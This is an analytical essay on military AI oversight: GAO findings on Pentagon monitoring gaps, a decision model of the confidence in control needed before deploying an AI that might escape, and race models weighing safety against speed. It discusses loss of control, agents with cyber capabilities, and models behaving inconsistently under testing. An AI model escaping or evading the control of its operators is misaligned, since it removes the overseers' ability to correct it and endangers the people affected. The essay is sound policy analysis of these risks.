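The Government Accountability Office published a survey of military AI on 14 October 2026. It asked officials about ten projects, out of more than 300, that use AI for jobs like identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ reports that officials from six of the ten projects had identified risks in using them in operations. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment.

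The last answer bears most directly on control, because if nobody watches a system in use, nobody will know when to correct it.

Finding operational risks is a good sign, because every weapon has some. The four officials who reported none may be the ones to worry about. Most of the projects had at least begun to apply the principles, and some were at an early stage. The sample is also small. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 65 per cent.

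Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to fix these problems, but officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

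Three people cannot check 300 projects in any depth. Other offices do most of the testing, but the Pentagon has also cut staff at the central testing office. The department has few people who could assess how imperfect the alignment is, even though its strategy accepts imperfect alignment.

### How sure of control a state would have to be

A simple calculation shows when accepting the risk makes sense. Suppose a state can deploy an AI that will bring dominance if the state keeps control of it. Suppose also that dominance has a value of 1, a stalemate 0.6, dominance by the rival 0, and losing control of the AI minus L, where a larger L means a worse disaster.

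If the state holds back, it has an equal chance of a rival victory, worth 0, and a stalemate, worth 0.6, so holding back is worth 0.3. If it deploys, it has a probability p of keeping control, worth 1, and otherwise loses L, so deploying is worth p − (1 − p)L. Deploying is better when this is more than 0.3, which means that p must be greater than (0.3 + L)/(1 + L).

The rival might also lose control of its own AI. Suppose it would keep control with the same probability p, and an escaped AI is equally bad whoever built it. Holding back is then worth 0.3 − 0.5(1 − p)L, and the threshold becomes (0.3 + 0.5L)/(1 + 0.5L).

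| L | Probability of control needed if the rival's AI cannot escape | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as rival dominance) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 65% | 53% |
| 10 | 94% | 88% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 98.6% |

In this illustrative example, the threshold depends much more on L than on the chance that a rival will win if America hesitates, which advocates of speed often stress. With L at 10 and no danger from the rival's AI, the threshold only falls from 94 to 91 per cent if holding back means certain defeat. Leaving the chance of defeat unchanged and lowering L from 10 to 0 cuts it from 94 to 30 per cent. Someone who thinks life under the rival would be about as bad as losing control to an AI should therefore take far bigger risks than someone who thinks losing control could kill everyone.

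People also differ about which uses could lead to such a loss. If Claude summarises an intelligence report badly, the operators can still stop it. L hardly applies to this use, and demanding 94 per cent certainty of control before allowing it would be silly. An agent with broad cyber skills and internet access is more dangerous, and an AI able to disarm a great power is more dangerous still. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment does not distinguish between these uses. It is sensible advice for most of what the Pentagon does with AI today, but could be terrible for the few systems that might bring decisive advantage.

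A state also wouldn't know p. Mythos 5, Sol and Astra behaved so differently from one test to another that nobody could tell whether the chance of controlling a much stronger model was 85 or 95 per cent. If L is 10, deploying would be worth the risk at 95 per cent but not at 85.

### When safety slows a competitor

Each side's caution depends on the other's, but the calculation holds the rival fixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then all at Oxford, modelled this dependence in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, everybody suffers a disaster.

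Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − d. The follower will want to do this if it prefers a risky AI of its own to the leader's safer one, which happens when s − d is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently when s is greater than d/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e, or 1 if its lead is big enough.

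This can be combined with the threshold above. Putting the earlier values on the same scale gives e = 1/(1 + L), so enmity is complete (e = 1) when L is 0 and falls to about 0.09 when L is 10. With a small lead of 0.05, the winner's AI has a 5 per cent chance of being safe if L is 0 and a 55 per cent chance if L is 10. The follower's enmity limits the leader here, so a leader might become safer by convincing its rival that losing control would be a catastrophe for both of them.

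In the model, adding teams can also make a race more dangerous, and the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill. Two teams that know they are equally skilled will cut safety to almost nothing. This weakens the case for rivals sharing information about their AI, although openness might also help them agree on limits, a possibility the model leaves out.

Making safety easier to achieve doesn't always offer an escape from the race, according to *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022). Competitors can put the resources they save into more performance, as some drivers with better brakes drive faster.

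### When safety makes a system more usable

*Racing to the Precipice* models an AI race in which safety never helps a team win. Military AI often works differently, because an army can't get much use out of a system it doesn't trust. Suppose one state's model could perform 100 kinds of mission, but the state trusts it with only 40. Its rival spends longer on testing and fields a weaker model that can perform 80, but trusts it with 56. The rival gets more military use out of its AI.

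Kane and Chaudhry object to the 30-day rule on the grounds that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because operators will learn not to trust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and will work around it. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the GAO linked responsible practices to faster adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that people should regard responsible AI as the same thing as AI that works in operations.

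That is true of failures soldiers notice. A commander whose drones keep crashing will demand better ones, and any state that fixes them gains an advantage. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that an agent escapes control, its operators will probably never see it happen during years of use. Work to reduce that risk slows a state down without making its AI visibly better. In a race, governments are most tempted to skip this work, which matters most for systems with a large L.

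### The charge that lower standards weaken the country

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a state that lowers its standards to win may fall behind because of it. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the big AI companies. They expect unreliable models to cause tactical and strategic mistakes and to give enemies weaknesses to exploit. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using talk of an arms race and extinction to push AI into defence, while replacing established safety engineering with vaguer terms of their own.

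Khlaaf and West's main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. He developed ways to measure the risk of nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and West conclude that a country can compete with a dangerous rival without giving up strict limits. They also think democratic institutions should set those limits, and technologists should only measure the risks.

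Starr's limit was for power stations, however, and the United States accepted much greater dangers with its nuclear weapons. In 1961 a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a disaster. America's bombers still deterred the Soviet Union, but it was partly luck that they never destroyed an American town.

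Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, especially when thousands of copies of a system could fail at once. But ignoring human performance altogether goes too far, because tired human crews also make fatal mistakes, such as shooting down friendly aircraft.

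Khlaaf and West's charge is most convincing where an enemy can exploit the AI's weaknesses. A state that accepts AI with hidden weaknesses like those of the Go programs may only appear to be ahead. But they don't measure how often lower standards have harmed a military more than speed has helped it, and drones in Ukraine suggest that rough weapons fielded quickly can be worth having.

### Spending a lead on safety

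In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a way to combine speed with caution. He wants the United States to race to superintelligence while guarding its secrets so closely that China cannot steal them. A lead of a year or two would let it spend perhaps six months aligning its AI at the most dangerous moment, when AI is rapidly improving itself, but a lead of only two months would leave no time to spare.

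*Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since a leader can take more safety precautions without losing its lead when d is larger. Suppose a pause for six months of work would raise the chance of control from 95 to 99 per cent. Using the earlier values with L at 10, deploying immediately is worth 0.45 and deploying after the pause is worth 0.89. The state should therefore wait if the rival's chance of winning in the meantime is below about 49 per cent. With L at 1, it should wait only if that chance is below about 8 per cent.

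The proposal works only if the government knows how far ahead it is, and intelligence agencies have often misjudged this. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles when the United States was. A government that made the same mistake about AI would not realize it had a lead to use. Trying to build a lead may also provoke the rival to attack or race harder.

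Even a government that knew it had a two-year lead would have to choose to give up some of it by slowing down. Its generals might prefer to use the whole lead to build weapons, and its companies would want to release their products. Hegseth's strategy requires monthly reports on how quickly the department's priority projects deploy AI, but it has no procedure for deciding that the country is far enough ahead to slow down.
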